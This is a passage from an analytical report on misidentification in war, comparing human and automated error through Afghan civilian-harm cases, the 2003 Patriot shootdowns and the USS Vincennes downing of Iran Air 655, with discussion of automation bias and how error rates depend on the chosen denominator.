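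In half of the 18 cases, the shooter could have avoided the mistake by knowing where a neighbouring unit was. In another third, he needed to know the position of a single friendly vehicle, which is harder to know. In the remaining three cases, the victim was so close to the enemy that only an IFF device would have distinguished them.

Friendly direct fire accounted for at least 1% of the vehicles that the visiting units lost. This is far below the 24% of deaths it caused in the Gulf War, partly because the resident force, which trains on the same ground all year, destroys so many of the visitors' vehicles that friendly fire makes up a smaller share of the losses. Dust may also have blocked some laser shots, though it would not have stopped a real shell.

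The artillery figures have a more useful denominator because they give a rate of friendly fire per engagement. Of all artillery missions in the exercises, 3.6% hit friendly forces. Only about a third of the missions hit anything, and about one in ten of those hit friendly forces. This rate may still be a poor measure of target recognition. Artillery crews usually fire at a location that someone else has given them, so they may hit friendly troops because somebody had the wrong position for the enemy or for those troops.

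It is also uncertain how well exercises represent combat. Soldiers face no real danger in them, and instructors sometimes make the situation deliberately confusing. Gadsden and Outteridge add that some participants may be settling personal grudges. The training center does not run its battles as experiments, so the results do not separate the effect of stress from other causes of error. To measure that effect, a researcher would have to show the same soldiers the same mix of hostile and harmless targets, when rested and when exhausted, and count how often they misidentified each kind. The same design would work for fear, by adding or removing a threat to the soldier, and for workload, by making it light or heavy.

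### Civilians mistaken for fighters

When American forces in Afghanistan killed civilians, commanders tended to assume that they had attacked a real enemy and hit people nearby. Lewis and Ilachinski (2022), in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, report that this assumption was wrong about half the time. In those cases, the forces had mistaken the civilians for fighters and aimed at them, an error that more accurate bombs do not prevent.

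Other publications give similar findings. Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis' *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2013), a paper for the Pentagon's Joint Staff, calls misidentification the primary cause of civilian casualties in Afghanistan. CNA attributes about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused there to misidentification. But these estimates are not independent, since Larry Lewis of CNA wrote the 2013 paper and co-wrote the 2022 one. They also don't clearly separate incidents from casualties. Half of incidents may not account for half of casualties, because an air strike on a convoy usually harms more people than a shot at a checkpoint.

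CNA has analysed about 2,000 incidents of civilian harm in several wars, including those in Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria, Somalia and Yemen. Lewis and Ilachinski use these incidents to trace how civilians come to harm. Misidentification has two main forms. In the first, soldiers misread a person's appearance or behaviour. In the second, which Lewis and Ilachinski call misassociation, the information about a fighter is correct but somebody attaches it to the wrong person. For example, a drone crew may follow the right car, lose sight of it, and start following a different one without noticing.

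Attacks on the right target can also harm civilians. Planners may overlook people inside a building, or civilians may walk into the area after planners have checked it. A weapon may miss, damage more than expected, or set off a second explosion. Attackers sometimes foresee and accept some harm before an attack, but in most of the cases CNA reviewed, they had not anticipated any.

CNA describes an incident in Kunar province in May 2011 in which soldiers at an American observation post misread people's appearance. They saw four people apparently digging and moving rocks on a ridge, near a position attackers had used before. The soldiers had been attacked every day for the previous week. None of the four wore a headscarf, so the soldiers took them to be men, and one seemed to have a weapon slung across the back. The commander approved an attack in self-defence. The people on the ridge were girls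 cutting grass with metal sickles, and they had taken off their headscarves to carry the grass. One girl died and four were wounded.

At checkpoints, soldiers and drivers often misread each other. In the first half of 2005, American forces in Iraq caused more than 500 civilian casualties when they believed an approaching vehicle or person was a threat. Drivers often failed to notice soldiers waving at them through the dust. Some soldiers used green lasers to warn drivers to stop, but drivers took green to mean go. In Afghanistan, commanders banned warning shots after a few had hit civilians. Lewis and Ilachinski found that the ban increased harm overall because it removed one of the few warnings that worked. Some of what looks like poor human judgment in these cases is the result of poor signals, which a force could change without replacing the soldier.

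### Errors made before anyone fires

The Kunar commander and his soldiers were looking at the same ridge. In other attacks, the person who fires depends on a description from someone far away. CNA describes in detail one such attack, in the Afghan province of Uruzgan on 21 February 2010.

A US Special Forces team had flown in to search the area and received intelligence that enemy fighters were about to attack. The crew of a Predator drone then saw two SUVs driving towards the team and assumed they belonged to those fighters. The crew watched the SUVs for about three and a half hours, during which they changed direction several times, stopped so that the passengers could pray, and moved away until they were about 12 kilometres from the team. A pickup truck also joined the SUVs.

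Analysts at another site were watching the same video. They often described it in less aggressive terms than the drone crew used with the team, and they told the crew that there were children in the vehicles, but the team never received that information. Helicopters attacked with missiles and then rockets, and stopped only when the pilots saw people running away in brightly coloured clothes like those Afghan women wear. The attack caused 23 civilian casualties.

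Psychologists call this confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. Vehicles that stop for prayers and then drive away are poor evidence of an imminent attack. But the drone crew had assumed from the start that the vehicles were hostile, and everyone further along received the crew's version.

A record of who fired would assign this error to the helicopter pilots, although they were the ones who finally recognised the civilians. Software that recognised vehicles perfectly would not have helped them, since there really were three vehicles. A direct line from the analysts to the team might have prevented the attack. Lewis, Verleysen and colleagues (2024), in *Preparing for Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response in Large-Scale Combat Operations*, often find this pattern in CNA's cases, where somebody knew a detail that would have stopped the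 attack but it did not reach the people who could act on it.

The American drone strike in Kabul in August 2021, during the withdrawal from Afghanistan, also resulted from an error made before anyone fired. The military believed the driver of a car was helping ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of the Islamic State, and that the car held explosive materials. The driver worked for an American aid charity. The strike killed him and nine other civilians, including seven children from his family, according to Hathaway and Khan (2024), in *"Mistakes" in War*. The Pentagon later called it a "tragic mistake".

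The attackers were wrong about at least two things, the driver's identity and the danger to the children. Correcting either error might have saved the family, but the two call for different remedies. Lewis and Ilachinski examined this strike and concluded that AI could possibly have helped. They propose tools that would warn operators rather than decide whom to attack. One would warn that additional people had entered the target area, and another that a vehicle was not the one the operators had been following. In Kabul, the first warning might have alerted operators to the children, but it would not have identified the driver as an aid worker.

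### What military records leave out

Khan, a journalist, sued the Pentagon to obtain its confidential assessments of more than 1,300 reports of civilian casualties, and visited the sites of over 100 incidents in Iraq, Syria and Afghanistan. Hathaway and Khan use this material to examine how American strikes went wrong. They distinguish misidentified targets from undetected civilians, secondary explosions, people who entered the area after the weapon was released, and faulty judgments about how much civilian harm an attack would justify. They conclude that such errors are far more common than governments generally acknowledge.

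Their criticism of the military's assessments matters for any human baseline. Investigators relied too heavily on inadequate video and used incomplete strike logs, and some units investigated themselves. After a 2019 strike in Baghuz, Syria, the unit that had ordered the attack also assessed the casualties. The US military later said the strike had killed 16 fighters, 4 civilians and 60 other people whom it did not classify as civilians, partly because women and children in the Islamic State sometimes took up arms. Between 5% and 80% of the dead were civilians, depending on who those 60 were.

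Missing cases usually make the count too low. Lewis and colleagues find that the Defense Department's assessments tend to underestimate civilian harm. In Afghanistan, Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis found reliable numbers only from 2009, the eighth year of the war.

Better tracking made it possible to calculate the share of strikes that harmed civilians, which CNA monitored every month for the international force in Afghanistan. When that share rose for several types of operation in January 2011, commanders changed their procedures and it fell again. Earlier changes had cut civilian harm by 20% within a year, and the 2013 paper found no sign that they had hindered the mission or made the force less safe. The human baseline can therefore improve a good deal with the same kinds of people making the decisions and no autonomous weapons.

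If a force also knows what share of the strikes that harmed civilians involved misidentification, it can estimate its wrongful engagements per strike. Suppose 2 in every 100 strikes harm civilians (an invented figure) and half of those were aimed at civilians by mistake (the estimate for Afghanistan). The rate is then 1 in 100. A force could fairly compare that rate with a machine's errors per strike, provided the machine had the same kind of mission and investigators examined its strikes just as thoroughly.

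Laboratory tests of a machine usually produce an error rate per harmless person observed. The records do not allow the same calculation for soldiers, because it would require counting the times they looked at a civilian and correctly held their fire. Soldiers make such decisions constantly, but hardly anyone writes them down. Lewis and Ilachinski describe one case, in which a helicopter crew saw two people digging in a road that military forces often used and suspected them of planting a bomb. Since there was no hurry, the crew moved to get a better view, saw that the two were children, and did not fire.

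Near misses are almost as hard to count. In the Gulf War, an American tank unit had just destroyed two Iraqi tanks when two more vehicles appeared, moving in the same direction. A gunner saw their wheels glowing hot in his thermal sight, as those of American infantry vehicles do, and correctly called out to hold fire. That story survived because it ended well and reflected credit on the gunner. Gadsden and Outteridge note that soldiers who fire at a friend and miss are less likely to own up.

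Missed threats can also go uncounted. If soldiers let a real bomber drive away, they may never learn of it, and if the bomb later kills someone, the report will probably record an enemy attack rather than a misidentification. A force can therefore make its soldiers look more accurate by telling them to shoot less, while some of the resulting casualties are counted separately.

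## Counting machine error: the Patriot shootdowns of 2003

An air defence battery should leave a fuller record than a foot patrol of the times it held fire, because its computer tracks the aircraft on its radar whether or not anyone fires at them. Patriot, the US Army's main weapon against aircraft and missiles, therefore seems a good place to start counting machine errors. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three aircrew. The public evidence is thin, though. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, investigated Patriot's performance but published only a short summary. The board found that the data were often insufficient to determine exactly what had failed.

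### How Patriot decides what to shoot at

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station, which is a van with a small crew. When the radar detects an object, the computer opens a track, a running record of the object's position and movement. It then classifies the object using its flight profile and other evidence, including whether it answers an IFF query. The object may be an aircraft, a cruise missile, a ballistic missile (which follows a high arc and falls on its target) or an anti-radiation missile (which homes in on radar signals such as Patriot's own). A friendly jet that descends towards a battery without answering can look much like an anti-radiation missile.

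John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the crew's role depends on the operating mode. In semi-automatic mode, an operator is in the loop and must authorise each engagement. In automatic mode, the operator is only on the loop, able to stop an engagement or abort a missile in flight. But automatic mode is mostly all or nothing, and operators have few chances to influence the computer's choices along the way.

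Patriot's engineers adapted the logic of its automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley thinks that much automation was reasonable for Safeguard. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where there is far more traffic that could be mistaken for a target. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it instructed crews not to use automatic mode. Crews switched to it in the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraq fired Scud ballistic missiles, because people could not control each step of such an engagement in the time available. Some later told stories of near misses with friendly aircraft. According to Hawley, the Army still came out of that war with far too much trust in the mode.

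### The Tornado

On the night of 22 March 2003, two British Tornado jets were returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reports that the second jet's ground crew had tested its IFF before the engines started and found it working, and that its navigator checked the switches at the proper times. Yet investigators found no firm evidence that the equipment answered any query during the flight. They thought its power supply had probably failed, and learned that the cockpit might not show such a failure.

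A Patriot crew in Kuwait was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. As the Tornado began its descent, its flight profile met the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and the crew's screen showed one coming straight at them. The battery sent an encrypted Mode 4 IFF query and got no reply. All coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted code, Mode 1, but nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes into the battery's equipment. The crew fired in self-defence. The missile hit the Tornado at about 18,000 feet and killed both men aboard.

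The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider picture of the airspace. The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry thought that a crew with that picture would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF. *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013), an MIT thesis, concludes that the battery depended on a single source of identification, Mode 4, which failed.

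The Ministry of Defence says the crew had about one minute to decide, whereas Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, says they had less than ten seconds. The two figures may be measured from different moments. The crew might have had time to ask the neighbouring battery about the track in a minute, but not in ten seconds. Even without asking, waiting might have helped, because the British board believed that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

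According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a Defense Department news story, US Central Command found that the crew had followed its procedures and rules of engagement. The computer had also worked as its programmers intended. Their criteria were broad enough to cover anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, but the British board thought the criteria should have been much narrower, to match the weapons Iraq was known to have.

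### The F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted someone to check before Patriot fired again. Hawley reports that they told batteries to keep their launchers on standby. The computer could stay in automatic mode, but it could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to "ready".

On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White of the US Navy was flying an F/A-18 near Karbala, returning to the aircraft carrier *Kitty Hawk*. According to Hawley, electromagnetic interference produced a false track, which the system reported as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at the battalion's command post gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired a PAC-3, a newer interceptor that switches on its own seeker as it nears the target. With no ballistic missile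 to find, the seeker locked on to White's aircraft.

The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports a different account from CENTCOM. One battery mistook the F/A-18 for a missile and told the command post, which labelled the aircraft's path as a missile track. Seconds later, another battery made the same mistake and concluded that it was under attack. The matching reports made everyone more confident, and the command post ordered two missiles launched. Both batteries had the same type of radar and computer, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it must have seemed.

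In 2019, CNA gave yet another account of the crew's part. It found that an operator approved the computer's recommendation to fire "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him", as quoted in Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*.

The accounts differ on whether an operator approved the shot, a command post ordered it, or nobody meant to fire. They also differ on the machine's mistake. In CENTCOM's version, the system classified a real aircraft as a missile. In Hawley's version, it reported a missile where there was nothing, and White happened to be nearby. Better software for telling aircraft from missiles might have saved White if CENTCOM's version is right, but not if Hawley's is.

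Investigators also differed over blame. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, who could have aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reported that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, but CENTCOM decided that disciplinary action was not warranted.

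In a separate incident, the pilot of an American F-16 mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site and fired on it, damaging its radar but hurting nobody. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reported that Patriot had shot down two coalition aircraft and targeted a third. If the third was the F-16, a mistake by the battery may have led to the pilot's. The incident still counts as a wrongful engagement by the pilot, since only the pilot fired.

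### Three rates from two errors

Patriot's two wrongful engagements can yield very different error rates.

| Denominator | Rate | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| 11 engagements | 18% | When Patriot fired, how often was it at a friend? |
| 41,000 coalition sorties | 1 in 20,500 | How likely was a coalition flight to end in a Patriot shootdown? |
| About 2.5 million possible observations | About 1 in 1.2 million | When a battery could observe a friendly aircraft, how often did it shoot it down? |

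The highest rate is more than 200,000 times the lowest, though all three describe the same month of war.

Hawley's figure of 18% comes from 11 engagements by American units, nine of them against real ballistic missiles. A commander needs this figure when judging how far to trust the next shot, but it depends heavily on how many missiles the enemy fires. Had Iraq fired 900 such missiles instead of nine, and had Patriot engaged them all and made the same two mistakes, the rate would have been 0.2%. The rate also differed by how Patriot classified the target. Nine of the ten tracks it engaged as ballistic missiles were real ones, while the only track it engaged as an anti-radiation missile was the Tornado.

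A pilot would care more about the rate per sortie (one flight by one aircraft). More Iraqi missiles alone would not have changed that rate. But the 41,000 sorties include flights that never came near a Patriot battery, so the risk to a pilot descending into Kuwait was presumably higher than the average of 1 in 20,500.

The rate per observation is the closest to a laboratory's error rate, but nobody counted the observations. The Defense Science Board says only that the possible observations were "in the millions", given the number of flights and some 60 Patriot units. Multiplying 41,000 flights by 60 units gives 2.46 million, which assumes that every unit could observe every flight once. Many flights were out of range of most units, while a battery might have classified a nearby aircraft repeatedly. If Hawley is right about the interference, the F/A-18 does not belong in this calculation,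 because the system never misclassified it. A better denominator for false tracks would be the number of hours the radars were on.

Two is also a very small number of errors, and with slightly different luck it could have been none or five.

An average error rate can mislead a pilot whose aircraft has a fault. The computer applied fixed criteria to the Tornado, so if twenty jets with failed IFF equipment had flown the same approach that night, it would presumably have classified all of them as missiles. Human crews also repeat mistakes, but twenty crews would probably not all have made this one.

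### The missiles it stopped

Patriot's record on missed threats was much better. Nine Iraqi ballistic missiles threatened areas it was defending, and it engaged all nine. The Defense Science Board counts eight successes and one probable success, and none of the nine caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. A CENTCOM spokeswoman told Arms Control Today that Patriot units had held their fire against six more missiles because of where they were going to land.

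These missiles were fairly easy targets in some respects, because they were slow and, unlike the Scuds of 1991, did not break up in flight. But their short range made them harder to intercept, as did the coalition's aim of hitting them high up in case they carried chemical weapons.

*Blue On Blue*, a television investigation by Riggs (2004), portrays the Army as uniformly full of praise for Patriot, which had shot down all nine missiles it engaged. That record fairly measures whether Patriot stopped missiles, but it omits the two friendly aircraft it shot down, just as the 18% figure omits the people whom the interceptions may have saved. Nobody can say how many people that was. One missile landing in a crowded camp could have killed more people than both shootdowns, or all nine could have landed in empty desert.

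### Why it went wrong

The Defense Science Board attributed the shootdowns partly to a mismatch between Patriot's largely automatic procedure and the conditions in Iraq. The procedure suited heavy missile attacks, in which a crew that stops to check each track may let missiles through. But in Iraq, coalition aircraft made about 4,000 flights over 30 days for every missile that Patriot engaged.

Real targets were so rare that even a very low rate of false alarms made a high share of Patriot's engagements wrongful. With nine real missiles to shoot at, Patriot could have kept that share to 1% only by making no more than one mistake in about 450,000 flights, an error rate 22 times lower than its actual one.

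The Board also criticised the equipment supporting the weapon. Mode 4 IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. The air defence systems did not share information reliably either, so a Patriot battery could be "very much alone".

Hawley traces the shootdowns to problems that began years before the invasion. Operational tests had shown that Patriot's computer sometimes misclassified tracks. Developers did not fully correct the problem, and the people who trained the crews did not hear about it. The Army assumed that operators would catch the computer's mistakes, but never tested whether they could. After 1991 it also cut their training and put less experienced soldiers in charge of the system. Those soldiers learned to perform set routines well, but learned little about when to doubt what was on the screen.

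The result was automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to overlook what it did not flag. Major General Michael Vane, who asked Hawley's laboratory to study the shootdowns, described the crew's working day as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley argues that people are very poor at this kind of supervision because they lose concentration when nothing happens for hours, then have to work out the situation from scratch when something does. If the crew is inadequately trained, a system that is formally under human supervision is fully automatic in practice.

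This complicates the Board's remedy of giving operators more control. Hawley's laboratory also recommended that soldiers make the final decision, but only if they had much more expertise. Hawley has since come to doubt that anyone knows how much training would be enough. In a heavy missile attack, operators can also create danger by intervening too often.

### Whose error rate is it?

The rates in the table reflect the combined performance of people and equipment. The British board listed eight contributory factors in the loss of the Tornado, and only one, the classification criteria, clearly concerned Patriot's software. The others included the rules of engagement, the crew's training, the missing Mode 1 codes, the aircraft's own IFF and the route it had to fly. The Register (2004) quotes a British account that describes a "system error" but also inexperienced troops who relied heavily on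 technology and lacked crucial equipment.

Measuring the computer's own error rate would require knowing every track it misclassified, including those on which nobody fired. There may have been many. Crews could have recognised some false alarms and ignored them, and Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft in this war, so a track wrongly labelled as a hostile aircraft should not have led to a launch. A Patriot allowed to engage everything it classified as hostile might have shot down more than two friendly aircraft. But better communications or a clearer order might have prevented both losses without any change to the software. The two shootdowns therefore set neither an upper nor a lower limit on how many friendly aircraft the machine would have shot down alone.

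They don't show how people would have done without it, either. In the Army's mock battles in California, 3.6% of artillery missions hit friendly forces, which makes Patriot's 18% look about five times worse. But the gunners did not have to pick out nine targets from among 41,000 friendly flights. A fair human baseline would come from crews who had the same radar data and time to decide, but no classification or recommendation from the computer. Hawley believes that people could not react fast enough to defend against ballistic missiles at all. If so, the realistic alternative to the automatic mode would be to leave some missiles unopposed.

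### What the Army changed

The quickest response came from the Air Force, which has operational control of Patriot units. After the second shootdown, it barred them from engaging anything without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too soon for a crew to ask permission, so in Hawley's view this took Patriot out of the war. Patriot made no more wrongful engagements, and it missed no threats only because Iraq happened to fire no more ballistic missiles.

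Later changes were less drastic. The Army increased oversight of decisions to fire, put incidents like those of 2003 into its training, and taught crews how to question the computer's classifications. Hawley thinks the most important change was that the Army accepted that the system is not always right. But training did not become much longer, and crews still moved on to other jobs before becoming truly proficient.

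In 2006, the Army ran an operational test of new software and a larger command team. According to Hawley, simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent". He had also warned that the test crews were not learning what they needed. In 2017, Hawley reported that similar incidents still occurred in tests of later upgrades, especially when events departed from the script.

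A more recent Army manual, which Brookings describes, allows crews to engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode, to reduce the risk of fratricide. Against ballistic and anti-radiation missiles, crews may use either mode and typically use automatic. This rule would not by itself have saved either aircraft in 2003, because Patriot had classified one as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile, and the manual still permits automatic fire at both.

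### Misidentifications since 2003

No public source gives a count of Patriot's wrongful engagements since the invasion, or of the aircraft it correctly spared. The best-known suspected case is the loss of a Ukrainian F-16 and its pilot, Oleksii Mes, during a Russian missile and drone attack in August 2024. EurAsian Times' *Patriot Missile Shot Down Ukraine’s F-16 Fighter Jet* relays a Wall Street Journal report that a Patriot may have hit the jet because Ukraine's batteries lacked Link 16, a network that shares aircraft positions. The Kyiv Independent (2024) cites two senior American officials who told the New York Times that this was unlikely. 112.ua, a Ukrainian news site, treats friendly fire as established but adds that the state has not confirmed it.

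Two incidents in the 2026 war with Iran could be mistakenly added to Patriot's record of misidentified targets. Arms Control Wonk's *Analysis of Patriot Incident in Bahrain* (2026) concludes that a Patriot interceptor, probably from an American battery, exploded at low altitude and damaged a neighbourhood. The explosion harmed people or property the crew had not aimed at, but it does not show that anyone misidentified a target.

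In the other incident, the United States lost three F-15E fighters over Kuwait in March. The War Zone's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* (2026) passes on a report, which it could not confirm, that the pilot of a Kuwaiti fighter launched all three missiles. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses", which might suggest a missile battery instead. If the report is right, one pilot shot down more friendly aircraft in a single incident than all the Patriot batteries combined did in the invasion of Iraq.

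## Dividing an error between crew and machine: the Vincennes

Patriot's computer classified a British Tornado as a missile, and the crew accepted the classification. Fifteen years earlier, on 3 July 1988, the crew of the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* had shot down an airliner that their ship's computer was tracking correctly. They fired two missiles at Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus flying from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, and killed all 290 people aboard.

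The Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that connects a powerful radar to computers, display screens and missile launchers. Aegis recorded what its radar detected and which buttons most of the operators pressed, so investigators could compare the aircraft's actual flight with what the crew believed about it. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry, and two of his superiors added their own opinions to its report, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988).

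### Seven minutes in two columns

The *Vincennes* was in a gun battle when the airliner took off. Iranian gunboats had fired near the ship's helicopter that morning, and the captain, Will Rogers, had gone after them into Iranian waters. One of the ship's two main guns then jammed. To aim the other, the ship turned so sharply that books and loose equipment fell off the desks in the combat information center, where the crew directs the fighting.

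The missiles hit the airliner about seven minutes after it first appeared on radar. Times in the table are in GMT and distances in nautical miles.

| Time | What Aegis recorded | What the crew reported |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | A new aircraft 47 miles away, at 900 feet, sending a code that airliners use | An operator labels it "unknown assumed enemy" |
| 06:50 | 6,160 feet at 34 miles, same code | The identification supervisor announces a military code and a possible F-14 fighter |
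| 06:51 | 7,000 feet at 29 miles | An officer tells headquarters that an Iranian F-14 is approaching; another suggests that it may be an airliner |
| 06:52 | 9,200 feet at 22 miles | A radio operator warns an "Iranian F-14" to turn away |
| 06:53 | 11,230 feet at 16 miles | Late in this minute, the captain begins to hear that the aircraft is descending |
| 06:54 | 12,370 feet at 12 miles, still climbing | More reports of a descent; the captain turns the firing key |

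The right-hand column is less reliable than the left because much of it depends on memory. The internal circuit that carried the reports of a descent is not on the investigators' list of recorded channels. Several men remembered an altitude of about 7,800 feet, but Aegis shows the airliner at that altitude only twice, once on its way up and once about half a minute after the missiles hit. Fogarty concluded that one supervisor had remembered the altitude of the falling wreck, but he accepted that reports of a descent had reached Rogers just before he fired.

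### How an airliner became an F-14

IFF equipment replies in several modes. Only military aircraft use Mode II, while both military and civilian aircraft use Mode III. The airliner replied only in Mode III, and its manufacturer had never delivered an Airbus that could reply in any other mode. Yet the identification supervisor saw a Mode II code, 1100, which American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s.

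He had selected the aircraft on his screen as it left the runway. The symbol moved out to sea with the airliner, but his IFF indicator kept showing replies from the distance he had first set. He had to change that distance by hand and did not do so for almost 90 seconds. Bandar Abbas was also a military airfield, and atmospheric conditions that day let radio signals travel unusually far, so the code most likely came from a military aircraft parked there.

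The main Aegis computer matched each IFF reply to a particular aircraft, and it never attached a Mode II code to the airliner. The supervisor's indicator did not match replies to aircraft. One could attribute the error to the supervisor, who left the setting alone, or to the design, which allowed the indicator to show one aircraft's reply while he was looking at another. Fogarty recommended that the Navy find a way to make the setting follow the selected aircraft automatically.

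The crew had other reasons to expect an attack. Headquarters had ordered ships to label every aircraft that took off from Iran "unknown assumed enemy", so the airliner had that label before anyone knew anything else about it. Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, and intelligence reports had warned of an attack over the Fourth of July weekend. The crew did check an airline timetable, but the flight had left 27 minutes late. Cox (2018), a Navy historian, adds in *The Fog of War* that the room was dark and that Bandar Abbas and Dubai were in different time zones.

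### Why the crew reported a descent

The false reports of a descent are harder to explain. After consulting a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist, Fogarty concluded that stress, fixation on the task and "unconscious distortion of data" may have played a major role. Most of the reports came from the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who relayed information about aircraft. After hearing of the Mode II code, he was sure he was watching an F-14. He repeated his warnings at every pause on the circuit and was shouting by the end. He seems to have interpreted what he saw to fit his belief. This is scenario fulfilment, one of the human weaknesses that Arkin hopes engineers can leave out of machines.

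The officer who advised Rogers on air threats passed these reports on without checking them, although the correct altitude was available on his console. He later testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". He trusted his colleagues over a computer that was right, which is almost the reverse of automation bias.

Fogarty also offered two simpler explanations. The coordinator may have called out only the distance, which was falling, and his listeners may have taken it for altitude. Or he may have confused the two numbers on his own display.

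A third explanation involves the numbers that ships use to label aircraft. The *Vincennes* first labelled the airliner 4474. A nearby frigate, the USS *Sides*, had labelled it 4131, and Aegis automatically adopted that number. The number 4474 then passed to an American jet over the Gulf of Oman. According to Cox, Rogers asked about 4474 and heard that it was descending at 450 knots. This correctly described the jet, which was about to land on an aircraft carrier.

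The investigation's data give this explanation some support. During the minute from 06:52, an operator on the *Vincennes* selected 4474 for five seconds, when the aircraft with that number was flying at 448 knots. The airliner was flying at about 360 to 385 knots in its last minutes, but two crew members remembered its speed as 445 or 450. Fogarty ruled out a mix-up because no two aircraft had shared the number 4131, but that does not rule one out for anyone who asked about 4474. However, the coordinator remembered the number changing while the airliner was still more than 30 miles away. If he was right, the old number does not explain his repeated reports.

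### Did the errors decide the outcome?

Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought none of these errors was critical. Without the F-14 label, he argued, the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile", and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. He also said that a civilian code proved little, because an attacker could send one as a disguise, and that an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles away could still have attacked, whether or not it was climbing. The reports of a descent, he noted, began only 20 to 30 seconds before Rogers decided to fire.

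Crowe blamed the situation instead. The ship was already fighting, and an aircraft from a military airfield was flying straight towards it without answering warnings. Rogers had less than five minutes to decide.

The other two officers thought the errors might have made a difference. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, wrote that the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Fogarty thought that if Rogers had relied on the computer's information alone, he might not have fired.

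Rogers's own behaviour partly supports each side. At 06:51, before the reports of a descent that Fogarty thought mattered, his crew told headquarters that the ship would fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away, which supports Crowe. But at 20 miles Rogers held his fire, because his crew had detected none of the radar signals that a fighter might send. He was evidently still weighing the evidence, so better evidence might have changed his mind.

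Crowe's argument also has a logical weakness, because he considers the errors one at a time. He finds that removing any single error would not have changed the result, but removing all of them might have. Without the errors, Rogers would have faced an unidentified aircraft climbing steadily inside a civilian air corridor and sending only a code that airliners use. Crowe's strongest remaining point would be the unanswered warnings, which were poor evidence of hostility. Fogarty found that the airline pilot was probably not monitoring the distress frequency, and that the warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were meant for.

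If Crowe was right anyway, his defence of the crew is a serious criticism of their orders. It implies that a well-informed crew, or a machine, following the same rules would also have shot down an airliner that left late and flew over a gun battle.

### What the crew of the *Sides* concluded

The *Sides* was about 18 miles from the *Vincennes* and tracked the same aircraft with its own radar. Its operators saw the aircraft climb and received roughly the same Mode III code. Two of them concluded it was a regular Iranian passenger flight and said they had told the officer in charge of the ship's weapons, who did not remember hearing it.

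The captain of the *Sides*, David Carlson, decided that the aircraft was no threat because it would not pass close to his ship, it sent no suspicious signals, F-14s had little ability to attack ships, and earlier flights had been harmless. He noted its altitude as 11,000 feet and turned his attention to an Iranian patrol plane. Cox goes further and writes that Carlson judged it to be an airliner but kept this to himself because he assumed that the *Vincennes*, with its better radar, had better information. Like the analysts who saw children in the Uruzgan convoy, Carlson could have stopped the attack but was not the one who fired.

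Comparing the *Vincennes* with the *Sides* comes close to a natural experiment, because two crews judged the same aircraft from similar data. The crew of the *Sides* judged it correctly, so people could reach the right answer from those data in the time available. But the *Sides* crew was not in a gun battle, and the aircraft was not flying towards them, so we can't infer from their success whether stress or poor displays misled the crew of the *Vincennes*.

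### The case against the designers

Fogarty called Aegis's performance excellent because it had worked as its designers intended. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, thinks this standard is too low. He argues in *Machine Failing* that software can pass every technical requirement and still fail the people who have to use it.

Ding traces such failures to the way armed forces buy software. Under the waterfall model, officials write the requirements, contractors design and build the system, and its operators try it only near the end, when fundamental changes cost too much. He applies the argument to two other accidents, the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and the 2017 collision of the USS *John S. McCain* with a tanker, which killed ten sailors. He contrasts these with the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, for which the US Air Force had software that its developers revised repeatedly with users' help.

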